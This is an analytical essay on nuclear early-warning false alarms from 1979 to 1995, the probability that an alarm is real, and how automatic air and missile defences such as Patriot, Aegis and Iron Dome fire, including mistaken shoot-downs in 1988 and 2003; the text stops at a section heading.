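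*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), an article on Podvig's website, reconstructs the alarms from declassified documents. At about 2.25 in the morning on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, and then showed 2,020 ICBMs. Six minutes after that the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine missiles, and later 220 ICBMs that had "already impacted". A threat assessment conference ran from 2.49 to 2.57, during which an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. It recurred, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again.

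According to Hart and Goldwater, the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were receiving different numbers. The first reason is an example of dual phenomenology, but the other two depended on people who knew what an attack should look like and could telephone each other.

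The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war and that the human part of the system had worked. But GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The 2023 article criticises the officers for taking more than half an hour to end the alert when they had satellite and radar data showing no attack, and suggests that their checklists had no entry for a display they did not trust.

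SAC already followed a limited automatic rule. Its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack, and he did so on both days, although by 6 June NORAD knew about the fault and was trying to reproduce it. Starting the bombers' engines did little harm because they could be shut down again. Afterwards SAC told its duty officers that under most conditions they should first compare NORAD's messages with data directly from the sensors.

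A launch-on-warning machine that relied on NORAD's messages would have fired on 3 June and probably on 28 May, if six seconds were long enough for it to act. A Perimeter-type machine with its own ground sensors would not have fired. But the Pentagon's display falsely showed missiles as having already landed, so if a machine had relied on that display for evidence of explosions, a broken chip would have met one of its launch conditions.

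### The satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a command centre south of Moscow reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch in the United States. It then reported four more launches and declared a missile attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to say whether the warning was valid.

The satellites, called Oko, had entered service only nine months earlier. They viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, at the edge of the Earth, so that a rocket's flame would stand out against black space and the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight. Forden and colleagues think reflected sunlight caused the alarm anyway. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile field in Montana lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight towards the satellite. According to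 Podvig, the official inquiry found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, which fits that explanation.

Petrov's crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but they could not see any launches in the satellite's pictures. Petrov also reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that the new system was not yet reliable. He reported a false alarm. Soviet radars could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack in time to be much use, since they would have detected warheads only about 15 minutes before impact.

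Podvig considers it extremely unlikely that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The alarm had probably gone up the chain automatically, and the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff could each assess it before any leader acted. There is no evidence that the General Staff considered acting. The most it could have done, with the leaders' approval, was to send the preliminary command, which did not itself launch missiles. Chatham House, the London research institute, likewise describes Petrov's report as preventing a situation that could have led to that command. Bruce Blair disagreed. The encyclopaedia entry *Stanislav Petrov* quotes him as saying that Soviet leaders, told of an incoming attack and with a couple of minutes to decide, "would make a decision to retaliate".

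Podvig has the better evidence, because the accounts of Soviet procedure agree that the leaders planned to wait for explosions. But he also writes that the system could technically launch on warning alone, and nobody can be certain that frightened leaders would have followed the plan. Although Petrov made the right judgement, it probably mattered less than the popular story suggests.

A machine that launched on satellite data alone would have fired. Requiring radar confirmation would have prevented the launch, but waiting for it would have used up half of the 30 minutes that the satellites were meant to provide. A Perimeter-type rule would not have fired even if the leaders had believed the alarm and switched it on.

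### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it. Forden and colleagues show how closely the rocket resembled a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. Its fourth stage appeared over the radar's horizon at about the speed and height of a Trident during its second stage, the burnt-out third stage trailed behind as a Trident's first stage would, and both types of rocket shed their nosecones at similar heights.

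The rocket was flying away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American ICBMs would take to Moscow. A Trident missile there could have been carrying warheads to explode at high altitude and blind the radars before the main attack. Norway had given notice of the launch, but it apparently never reached the radar operators, so the people on duty had no more information about the rocket than the machine did. Russian satellites showed no launches from the American ICBM fields, which would have made little sense if the rocket were the start of a larger attack. The officers followed it for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

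President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, later called the incident the "single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", in an account collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). Podvig told Russia Matters he would rate the danger at three out of ten. He doubts that the alarm ever reached Yeltsin, because no disinterested source has confirmed that the briefcases were active that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to him the day after. Yeltsin also had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had made Russia look weak, and the officers who ran the warning system were trying to avoid a takeover by the missile forces.

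A rule that required only a radar detection of a single missile would probably have triggered a launch. Requiring satellite confirmation would have prevented this, but Russia's satellites could not reliably see launches from the Atlantic or the Pacific, so they could not have confirmed a real Trident attack either. Designers would have had to accept a system that did not respond to submarine-launched missiles, or drop the satellite requirement for the kind of attack that gave Moscow the least warning.

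### Which rules would have fired

The table compares four possible rules. The second rule's minimum of 100 missiles is invented to represent Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five.

| False alarm | Fires if any display or sensor reports an attack | Fires if it reports at least 100 missiles | Fires if satellites and radars both report it directly | Perimeter-type rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
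| Test data, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Faulty chip, 1980 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Probably | No | No | No |

Requiring a minimum attack size, as Petrov's argument implies, would have prevented an automatic launch in 1983 and 1995, when natural phenomena or a research rocket looked like a few missiles. It would not have helped with computer faults, which produced false attacks of any size. Between 9 November 1979 and 6 June 1980, American screens showed at least 1,000 missiles on four separate days, and an automatic system relying on them could have started a nuclear war each time. A minimum size would also prevent a response to a small strike on the capital, the attack that most worries supporters of automation.

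Neither of the two rules on the right would have launched in these false alarms. A Perimeter-type rule would launch by mistake only if communications broke down and either a real explosion occurred or several kinds of instrument failed together. The reliability of the rule based on two kinds of sensor depends on whether both can be wrong at the same time.

### The chance that an alarm is real

Suppose that an alarm sounds. Let a be the chance of an attack on that day, d the chance that the system detects an attack if there is one, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm on a day without one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the alarm is real:

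d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

Suppose, for illustration, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm each day. In quiet times the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100,000 a day. Ten million such days would bring 100 attacks, 99 of them detected, and about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real. During a severe crisis the chance of an attack might be 1 in 100 a day. Then 10,000 days would bring 99 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so about 91 per cent of alarms would be real.

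The same alarm from the same equipment can therefore be almost certainly false or almost certainly real, depending on a, the probability of an attack before the alarm, which no sensor measures. Petrov was estimating a when he reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely. A launch-on-warning machine also needs an estimate, even if its designers never write one down, because firing on every alarm amounts to assuming that a is always high. Setting the machine to fire only in a crisis requires somebody to decide how bad the crisis is. If leaders believe that a is 1 in 100 and it is actually 1 in 10,000, an alarm they think is 91 per cent likely to be real is only 9 per cent likely to be real.

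A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. Suppose it has the same detection rate and false-alarm rate, and the rule requires both sensors to report an attack. In ten million quiet days there would be 98 real joint alarms and about 10 false ones, so a joint alarm would be real about 91 per cent of the time. If one false alarm in ten had a cause that affected both sensors, there would be about 1,000 false joint alarms instead of 10, and a joint alarm would be real only about 9 per cent of the time.

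| When the alarm sounds | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor, quiet day | 1% |
| One sensor, severe crisis | 91% |
| Two independent sensors, quiet day | 91% |
| Two sensors, a tenth of false alarms shared, quiet day | 9% |

The figure of one shared cause in ten is not pessimistic, since the faults of 1979 and 1980 both lay in equipment that handled data from every sensor. They are two of the four best-known alarms, though famous cases are a poor sample. Coincidence is another danger. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the 1979 and 1980 alarms could have gone much worse if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time. Soviet forces had fired missiles towards the Pacific eleven weeks before the chip failed in 1980.

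A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 a day may also be too low. Officers convened four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about one every 137 days, which is roughly seven times that rate. They did so only after sorting through thousands of lesser detections.

The launch threshold from the first section, M / (M + F), is 99 per cent if holding fire would do a hundredth of the harm of a mistaken launch. None of the alarms in the table comes close to that on a quiet day. If the two harms were equal, the threshold would be 50 per cent. A joint alarm from two independent sensors would pass it easily, but a joint alarm from sensors with a shared fault would not, and nobody would know beforehand which kind of sensors they had.

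### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Several researchers have tried to turn such figures into a yearly probability of nuclear war. In the 1980s Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott used the published counts of missile display conferences to estimate how often an alarm in a crisis might last longer than leaders could wait. The answer depends heavily on the time available. An alarm that takes eight minutes to resolve, as in 1979, is harmless if leaders have fifteen minutes but may be fatal if they have six.

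Another worry was that two alarms might overlap and seem to confirm each other. By the Senate's figures, American officers held 147 conferences about possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980, about 98 a year. If these came at random, two would begin within ten minutes of each other roughly once every five or six years. Real alarms cluster, though, because one Soviet exercise or faulty computer can produce several. The count is also a poor guide to the risk of war, because most of these conferences ended quickly and nobody at the time thought of launching.

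Barrett, Baum and Hostetler published a fuller model of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia in 2013. It multiplies the rate of serious false alarms by the chance that officers and leaders would misread one and the chance that they would then launch. They used a range instead of a single figure for each factor. Their estimates of the annual risk run from a small fraction of 1 per cent to several per cent, depending partly on whether leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis or also in calm times.

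A simpler calculation shows why the range is so wide. Four threat assessment conferences in 18 months is about 2.7 a year. If the chance that leaders would launch after each one were 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk would be about 0.03 per cent. At 1 in 100, it would be about 2.7 per cent. The historical record is little help in choosing between them, because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. Even 30 serious alarms without a launch would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance per alarm was below about 10 per cent. Estimates near the top of the range are harder to reconcile with several decades without such a war, though at 1 or 2 per cent a year luck would be enough to explain it.

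The risk of a false launch is higher with a launch-on-warning machine, and much simpler to calculate. The most uncertain factor in these models is the chance that leaders would act on a false alarm. A machine would almost certainly launch on any false alarm that met its criteria, so the yearly risk is the rate of such alarms. On the illustrative figures above, a machine that required two independent sensors to agree might launch falsely once in 2,700 years. If the sensors shared a tenth of their false alarms, it would do so once every 27 years.

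### Machine learning in early warning

Most current work on AI in early warning uses machine learning to sort data and does not automate the launch decision. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several projects and proposals. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and look for connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. Other tools could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or recognise readings that indicate a broken sensor. Faster sorting could leave a president more of the 30 minutes to think.

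It is less clear that such tools would have prevented the four false alarms. They might have helped most in 1980, because software can easily detect anomalies like random 2s that differ from one command post to the next. NORAD's own remedies, such as changing the test message and checking what it sent, were simpler. The tools would have been little use in 1979, because the engineers had designed the simulated attack to look real. In 1983 the software would have needed examples of sunlight reflected from high clouds at that angle, and a satellite system in its first year had few or none. The Soviet Union's remedy was to also watch the same missile fields from a second angle.

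The Norwegian rocket is the most worrying case. The Black Brant XII was larger than anything previously launched from that site, and it resembled a Trident in several features that software would compare. A classifier trained on known missiles might well have classified it as a Trident with high confidence. The evidence against an attack was the rocket's direction and the absence of other launches. Software could account for both only if its designers had anticipated a single missile flying in the wrong direction.

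Merging the data into a single score, as Chinese researchers have proposed, could also remove a check that worked in 1980, when officers compared NORAD's analysis with the original sensor data. The 2023 article on Podvig's site describes a hypothetical version of the 1980 alarm in which a sophisticated algorithm produces a situation assessment in place of the faulty numbers. Calling NORAD might not settle whether the assessment was right, because the officers there might not know how the algorithm reached its conclusion either.

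Engineers can measure f, the false-alarm rate, by running the software for years in peacetime. Without real attacks to test it on, they cannot measure d, the chance of detecting an attack. The 99 per cent in the example above is a guess, and engineers would have to make a similar one from simulations. Even f might change in a war, when satellites could be damaged, radars jammed and the sky full of conventional missiles, because software that had been almost perfect in peacetime would then be working with data unlike any it had learned from.

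Better software may also make people less careful. Podvig lists the unreliability of Soviet equipment among the factors that reduced the danger, because operators expected malfunctions. An article reposted by Latest Australia News (2021) concludes that if the system had been highly reliable, Petrov might not have hesitated. On the figures above, a system with one false alarm in 1,000 days would give an officer one about every three years. If machine learning cut that to one in 10,000 days, most officers would never see one. An alarm on a quiet day would still be false about 91 per cent of the time, but automation bias would make that very hard for the officer to believe.

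Deliberate deception is harder to guard against than error. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have coped with a real attack if false data had come first, and an enemy might want to cause that confusion. Someone who wanted two other countries to go to war might try to fake an attack by one on the other. Machine learning can help to detect crude fakes, but a competent deceiver would imitate whatever the software treats as proof and try to fool both kinds of sensor at once. The second sensor would then no longer be an independent check. If a successful fake is as likely as a real attack, an alarm is at most 50 per cent likely to be real, even if neither sensor ever fails.

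## How air and missile defences fire without a human order

A missile-defence system that mistakes a computer fault for an attack usually wastes an interceptor, but it can also kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, as Patriot did in 2003. Militaries have long accepted that risk. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, dates the first automatic air defence, the Mark 56, to the Second World War and counts at least 89 countries with such systems. Scharre and Horowitz counted far fewer, 30, because SIPRI includes systems that cannot fire until a person approves.

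### One engagement, from the first echo to the second shot

Suppose a ballistic missile is heading for an air base that a Patriot battery defends. The battery has a radar, eight launchers and a truck that serves as the control station, where the crew sits beside the computer that runs the engagement. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-100-2*, an air defence manual, describes what happens next.

When the radar detects an object in its sector, the computer joins successive echoes into a track. The track shows the object's speed and direction, which help to identify it. Something falling at more than a kilometre a second is almost certainly a ballistic missile, because aircraft don't fly like that. It is harder to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, so the system can also send a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe. An aircraft that replies correctly is friendly, but one that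 doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile.

The computer then works out which tracks are threatening and in what order to engage them, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*. It picks a launcher and prepares the commands for launch and for the interceptor's first turn. Unless the battery is in automatic mode, the operator must still authorise the shot, but may only have to accept or refuse the top entry on the software's list.

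After launch, the radar guides the interceptor close to the target, where the interceptor's own seeker takes over. The crew and the computer then check whether the target is still flying. If it is, and time and interceptors remain, the battery can fire again. A launcher holds four of the older interceptors or sixteen of the newer PAC-3 type, so a full battery can fire between 32 and 128 interceptors before reloading.

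Phalanx, the gun that defends ships at close range, uses a much shorter test. In SIPRI's summary, it checks whether an object is approaching, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its path, and how fast it is moving. The gun ignores anything slower or faster than preset limits. Guns of this type rarely have identification friend or foe, so they rely on speed and path.

### Who fires, and who sets the rules

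Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, links their radars, computers and missiles. Iron Dome is Israel's defence against short-range rockets. The table compares them with Patriot and Phalanx.

| System | What the computer does before firing | Who fires |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Tracks objects; identifies them if the crew has switched on rules for doing so | The crew in the "Auto SM" setting; the computer in "Auto-Special", unless the crew halts it |
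| Patriot | Tracks, classifies and ranks; identifies if set to automatic | The operator in semi-automatic mode; the computer in automatic mode, unless the operator halts it |
| Phalanx | Everything | The computer, once the crew has switched it on |
| Iron Dome | Predicts where each rocket will land, ignores harmless ones, picks an interceptor | Accounts conflict |

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's CSET, found that the US Army and Navy used Patriot and Aegis very differently, though the two systems can do much the same things. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several sailors work on identifying each radar contact, even when Aegis could do it alone. SIPRI reports that ships used Aegis's fully automatic setting only to defend themselves against anti-ship cruise missiles.

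Several groups set the firing criteria at different times. Engineers write the algorithms years in advance. Hawley learned from a contractor that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where airliners do not fly. Commanders in a war zone then add rules of engagement, self-defence criteria and airspace orders, and staff enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to mark where it is safe to shoot. The crew adjusts the last settings and switches the system on.

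The criteria also change during a campaign. When American destroyers began shooting down missiles and drones fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement, the Navy needed about 40 days to retrieve and analyse the data from an engagement. By January 2025 it needed about 48 hours, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. Crews must also tune the radar to the temperature and the sand in the air, a former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz (2025) in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*. He warned that crews who get used to discarding false echoes "could end up dropping a missile".

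### What ten seconds of approval costs

The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile from radar until it is close. A radar 15 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. The missile covers that distance in 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, or in 29 seconds at 850 metres a second. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives a speed of 1,100 kilometres an hour for Houthi cruise missiles, which is close to the lower of these speeds.

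If a person takes 10 seconds to approve a shot, the slower missile comes 3 kilometres closer and the faster one 8.5. In 20 seconds, they come 6 and 17 kilometres closer. The delay may leave the ship fewer chances to fire, check the result and fire again. Suppose the ship needs 6 seconds from detection to launch, the time SIPRI reports for Britain's Rapier system. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that its interceptors average one kilometre a second, that it needs 3 seconds after a miss to fire again, and that it cannot hit anything closer than 2 kilometres.

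| Time to approve each shot | Shots at a 300 m/s missile | Shots at an 850 m/s missile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 |
| 10 seconds | 3 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 0 |

The ship has time for human approval against the slower missile. If each interceptor succeeds 80 per cent of the time, two shots stop the missile 96 per cent of the time, even with a 20-second delay before each. Against the faster missile, a 10-second approval delay leaves time for only one shot, which lowers the chance from 96 to 80 per cent, and a 20-second delay leaves the ship with only its guns. The captain could restore the 96 per cent chance by firing two interceptors together after a single 10-second approval, but would then use two every time.

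On 30 January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile got within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it, a senior defence official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). At the speed Tollast gives, the missile was about six seconds from impact, so an approval that took 10 seconds from that point would have come too late. According to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*, American ships had usually intercepted earlier missiles at eight miles or more, which left more than 40 seconds at the same speed. The official wouldn't explain why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped this one.

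Tanks have even less time, and SIPRI found that all 17 of the tank defences it examined were designed to work without human approval.

Ballistic missiles with longer ranges give a person more time to decide. Slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course (2004) put the flight time of Iraq's Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes and its Al Hussein at six to seven. Patriot's radar covers only the last part of such a flight, so the engagement is still very short. But a crew with early warning from satellites or distant radars would know that a missile was coming and could easily approve one interception in advance. The case for automatic firing against ballistic missiles therefore depends mostly on how many arrive at once.

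### Twenty missiles at once

An attacker can try to saturate a defence by firing more missiles at once than it can handle. If each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time and failures are independent, two interceptors fired at the same missile both miss 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so the pair stops it 96 per cent of the time. With a pair fired at each of 20 incoming missiles, the chance of stopping them all is 0.96²⁰, or about 44 per cent.

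| Interceptors fired at each missile | Interceptors used | Chance of stopping one missile | Chance of stopping all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80% | 1% |
| 2 | 40 | 96% | 44% |
| 3 | 60 | 99.2% | 85% |
| 4 | 80 | 99.8% | 97% |

These success rates are realistic for good equipment. *How Did Israel's Missile Defense Perform in the “12-Day War”?* estimates that a single Israeli Arrow interceptor succeeds 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It is optimistic to assume that shots fail independently, because a jammed radar or a faulty track would spoil every shot at the same target.

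A defence with enough time can fire one interceptor at each missile, watch, and fire again only at those that got through. Against a salvo of 20, this takes an average of 24 interceptors (20, plus 4 for the misses) instead of 40, and stops the same 96 per cent of missiles. A slow approval may leave no time for the second round, so the defender would have to fire two at each missile from the start, using 16 more interceptors.

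Choosing targets saves even more. Suppose the defender has 40 interceptors and half of the 20 incoming missiles will land in empty desert. Firing two interceptors at every missile would stop all ten dangerous ones 66 per cent of the time. Firing four at each dangerous missile and none at the others would raise that to 98 per cent. Iron Dome works this way, ignoring rockets that will fall on open ground or in the sea.

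Matching batteries to missiles quickly becomes too large a calculation for a person. If three batteries could each engage any of 20 missiles, there would be about 3.5 billion (3²⁰) ways to assign one battery to each missile, and the best choice changes as the missiles move. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* describes Iron Dome calculating more than 800 possible interceptions for each target within seconds, while respecting no-fire zones and avoiding friendly aircraft. An officer who took 10 seconds over each of 20 missiles would need more than three minutes.

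Assigning the wrong interceptor to a missile can lead to deaths. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, a ballistic missile hit a building in Beit Shemesh and killed nine people after several interceptors had missed it. Senior officials later told Ynet (2026) that the air force had not used an Arrow, which would have had a significantly better chance of stopping the missile. They did not explain who or what had chosen the other interceptors, so the case does not show whether automation was to blame.

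A commander could still make the decision to fire by approving the computer's plan for the whole salvo at once, which would take ten seconds in total instead of ten seconds per missile. But approving 40 launches that nobody has time to examine is very close to switching on automatic mode.

### The case for letting the machine fire

Missile defence suits automation better than nuclear retaliation does. A system can recognise an incoming missile by its speed and path, which radar can measure, whereas recognising a nuclear attack also means judging an enemy's intentions. The defended area is often small, such as a ship or an air base, so it is possible to determine whether an object will hit it. Engineers can test the system against real targets, and crews have used such systems for decades. Some advocates of human control agree. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to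 Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes that people should have at least five seconds to review lethal decisions that are not time-critical, but exempts defences against incoming missiles because physics limits the time they have to respond.

The argument from speed and path is strongest for ballistic missiles and much weaker for drones. An officer who spoke to Ziezulewicz said he would know a missile from Yemen at once and shoot it down, but that drones "just act like airplanes". The former destroyer captain described an unknown contact flying towards the carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots (about 175 metres a second). He would first take it for an American F-18, but a drone may appear on the same bearing at the same range, and people or radars sometimes swap the two tracks. Hawley's early studies of Patriot found its automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because the algorithms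 handled ambiguous cases poorly.

The combat record supports computer-run defence in general. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel, according to CTech. Israel's Ministry of Defense reported in *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* that defences intercepted 86 per cent of the ballistic missiles and over 99 per cent of the drones. In the 2026 war Iran fired about 650 more missiles, half of them with warheads that scatter small bombs, and killed 20 Israelis, according to The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles* (2026). Partway through that war the Israeli military put its success rate at 92 per cent against more than 400 missiles, according to Lappin's *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles*, which also reports direct hits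 on the towns of Arad and Dimona. For the much smaller rockets that Hamas fired in October 2023, Reuters' *Israel's Iron Dome* gives a reported interception rate of about 90 per cent.

The United Arab Emirates faced a clearer case of saturation. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, its radars detected 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones, according to ministry figures reported in Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026). By 6 March, three people had died and the totals had reached 205 ballistic missiles, of which defences had destroyed 190, and 1,184 drones, of which they had intercepted 1,110 (Dawn, *UAE intercepts 9 missiles, 109 drones*, 2026). The defences had therefore stopped 94 per cent of the drones and 93 per cent of the ballistic missiles. However, 13 of the 15 missiles they did not destroy fell in the sea. If the crews deliberately let those go, the defences stopped 99 per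 cent of the missiles they tried to stop.

Fainberg and Fadlon (2026), in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, put Emirati interception rates "consistently above 95%" over the whole war, slightly better than the ministry's own drone count for the first week, but say censorship makes the figures hard to verify. The ministry later published less about its success rate, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). Qatar reported stopping 63 of 65 missiles and 11 of 12 drones in the opening attack (Middle East Eye). The governments that own the defences supplied all these numbers and have good reason to make them look high. The small number of deaths is better evidence, because bodies and ruined buildings are harder to hide than a missed interception.

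Ukraine's record is harder to reduce to one rate because Russia has mixed drones, decoys and missiles in changing proportions since 2022. In May 2023 a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Russia had presented as unstoppable, and the Pentagon confirmed the interception. Fainberg and Fadlon report that Ukraine's experience with drones was valuable enough for it to send 201 military advisers to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar in March 2026. They believe Iran used cheap drones partly to drain the stock of expensive interceptors. A machine that fired at everything it could hit would help an attacker do that, so the criteria for automatic fire have to include when to save ammunition.

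Moshe Patel, an Israeli missile-defence official, said in CSIS's *Missile Defense in Israel* that Iron Dome had saved thousands of lives. Figures for the ballistic missiles of June 2025 allow a rough check. About 77 of the 550 got through, and the attacks killed 28 civilians, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. That is about one death for every three missiles that got through. If the other 473 had been equally deadly, they would have killed about 170 more people. The true number could well be higher, since crews give priority to missiles heading for cities. The ministry estimated that defences prevented seven times the damage Israel suffered, which is close to the ratio of missiles that didn't get through to those that did (473 to 77, or about six). For Patel's claim to be right, the rockets Iron Dome intercepts would have to be nearly as deadly as ballistic missiles, which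 seems unlikely because their warheads are much smaller. Interception has still saved many lives, probably hundreds in the 2025 and 2026 wars together.

### How often the machines fired by themselves

The lives saved by these interceptions support the case for automatic firing only if nobody approved the shots, and governments rarely disclose whether anyone did. The tallies from Israel and the Gulf list interceptions but not which mode the battery was in.

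Hawley reports that American crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 and again in 2003, when the Army engaged what it took to be ballistic missiles 11 times. After the mistaken shoot-downs of 2003, the Air Force had to approve every American Patriot shot, and this rule was still in force in 2017. Other countries set their own rules for their Patriot batteries.

Ziezulewicz's account of watch teams identifying contacts and authorising fire suggests that people approved most interceptor launches in the Red Sea. The USS Gravely's shot was probably an exception. Lendon reports in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that it was the first use of the Phalanx gun in that campaign. The Navy has not disclosed which mode the gun was in, but with six seconds left before impact, it almost certainly fired by itself.

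Iron Dome is the most important gap in the evidence, because it has fired more often than any of the other systems and accounts conflict on whether soldiers make the decision to fire. Mosaic's *How Israel's Breakthrough Missile-Defense System Came to Be* (2018) states that rockets from Gaza left less than 15 seconds to respond, so the system decided alone while five soldiers watched, with no time to press a button. An operator told Israel Today that soldiers make the final decision and push the firing switch, and Defense Update also describes the system prompting the operator. Both could be true at different ranges, and SIPRI expects the mode to depend on the threat. A launcher can fire its 20 interceptors in about 10 seconds, according to the missile expert Uzi Rubin, quoted by Reuters. At that rate, a soldier pressing the switch during a heavy barrage could hardly judge each rocket separately.

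## Friendly and civilian aircraft shot down, with and without automation

Human approval might prevent more mistakes in calm conditions than during a heavy barrage. Mistaken shoot-downs can help test this, because investigators have usually reconstructed what the equipment showed, what the crew believed and who or what released the weapon. In some cases people misread correct data, and in others they trusted a wrong classification or had no time to question it.

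### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, and was climbing along a commercial route to Dubai.

The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing, flying at an airliner's speed and sending a civilian transponder code. But a sailor reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The American inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought he had probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Another sailor looked for the flight in a list of scheduled departures and missed it because it had left 27 minutes late. Crew members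 then began calling out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The inquiry concluded that stress and fixation on the task might have led the crew to distort the data without realising it.

Aegis supplied accurate height, speed and transponder data but left the crew to work out what the aircraft was, so *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes a little too far in citing this as a case in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. The system also made the data hard to use. Its large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small display. Later analysts found another possible source of error. Two ships had given the airliner different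 track numbers, and after the system kept one, it reused the other for a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft.

The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate that was not fighting gunboats, judged from similar data that the aircraft was no threat, so a human check could have prevented the shootdown. Automatic firing probably could have avoided it too, since ships reserved Aegis's automatic setting for anti-ship cruise missiles, and an airliner climbing through 12,000 feet would not have looked like one.

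### A fighter mistaken for a missile

In the two Patriot errors of 2003, by contrast, the computer misidentified the aircraft. On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the identification challenge, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in what they took to be self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed, and killed both airmen.

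The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were much too broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world and not only those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not compare the track with the wider radar picture. The crew approved the shot, but everything they knew about the target came from the computer that had misclassified it.

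Ten days later, Patriot shot down the US Navy F-18 without anyone approving the shot. An officer's order to ready the launchers had let the automatic mode fire at a false missile track. As Hawley reconstructs it, the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight and, while searching for a ballistic missile, found the F-18. He doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

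An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. Both crews had trusted the system, as their training and commanders encouraged them to do. He counts these two errors among 11 engagements, a rate of 18 per cent, but 11 is far too few to estimate how often Patriot would make such mistakes in another war.

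### An airliner that seemed to be approaching

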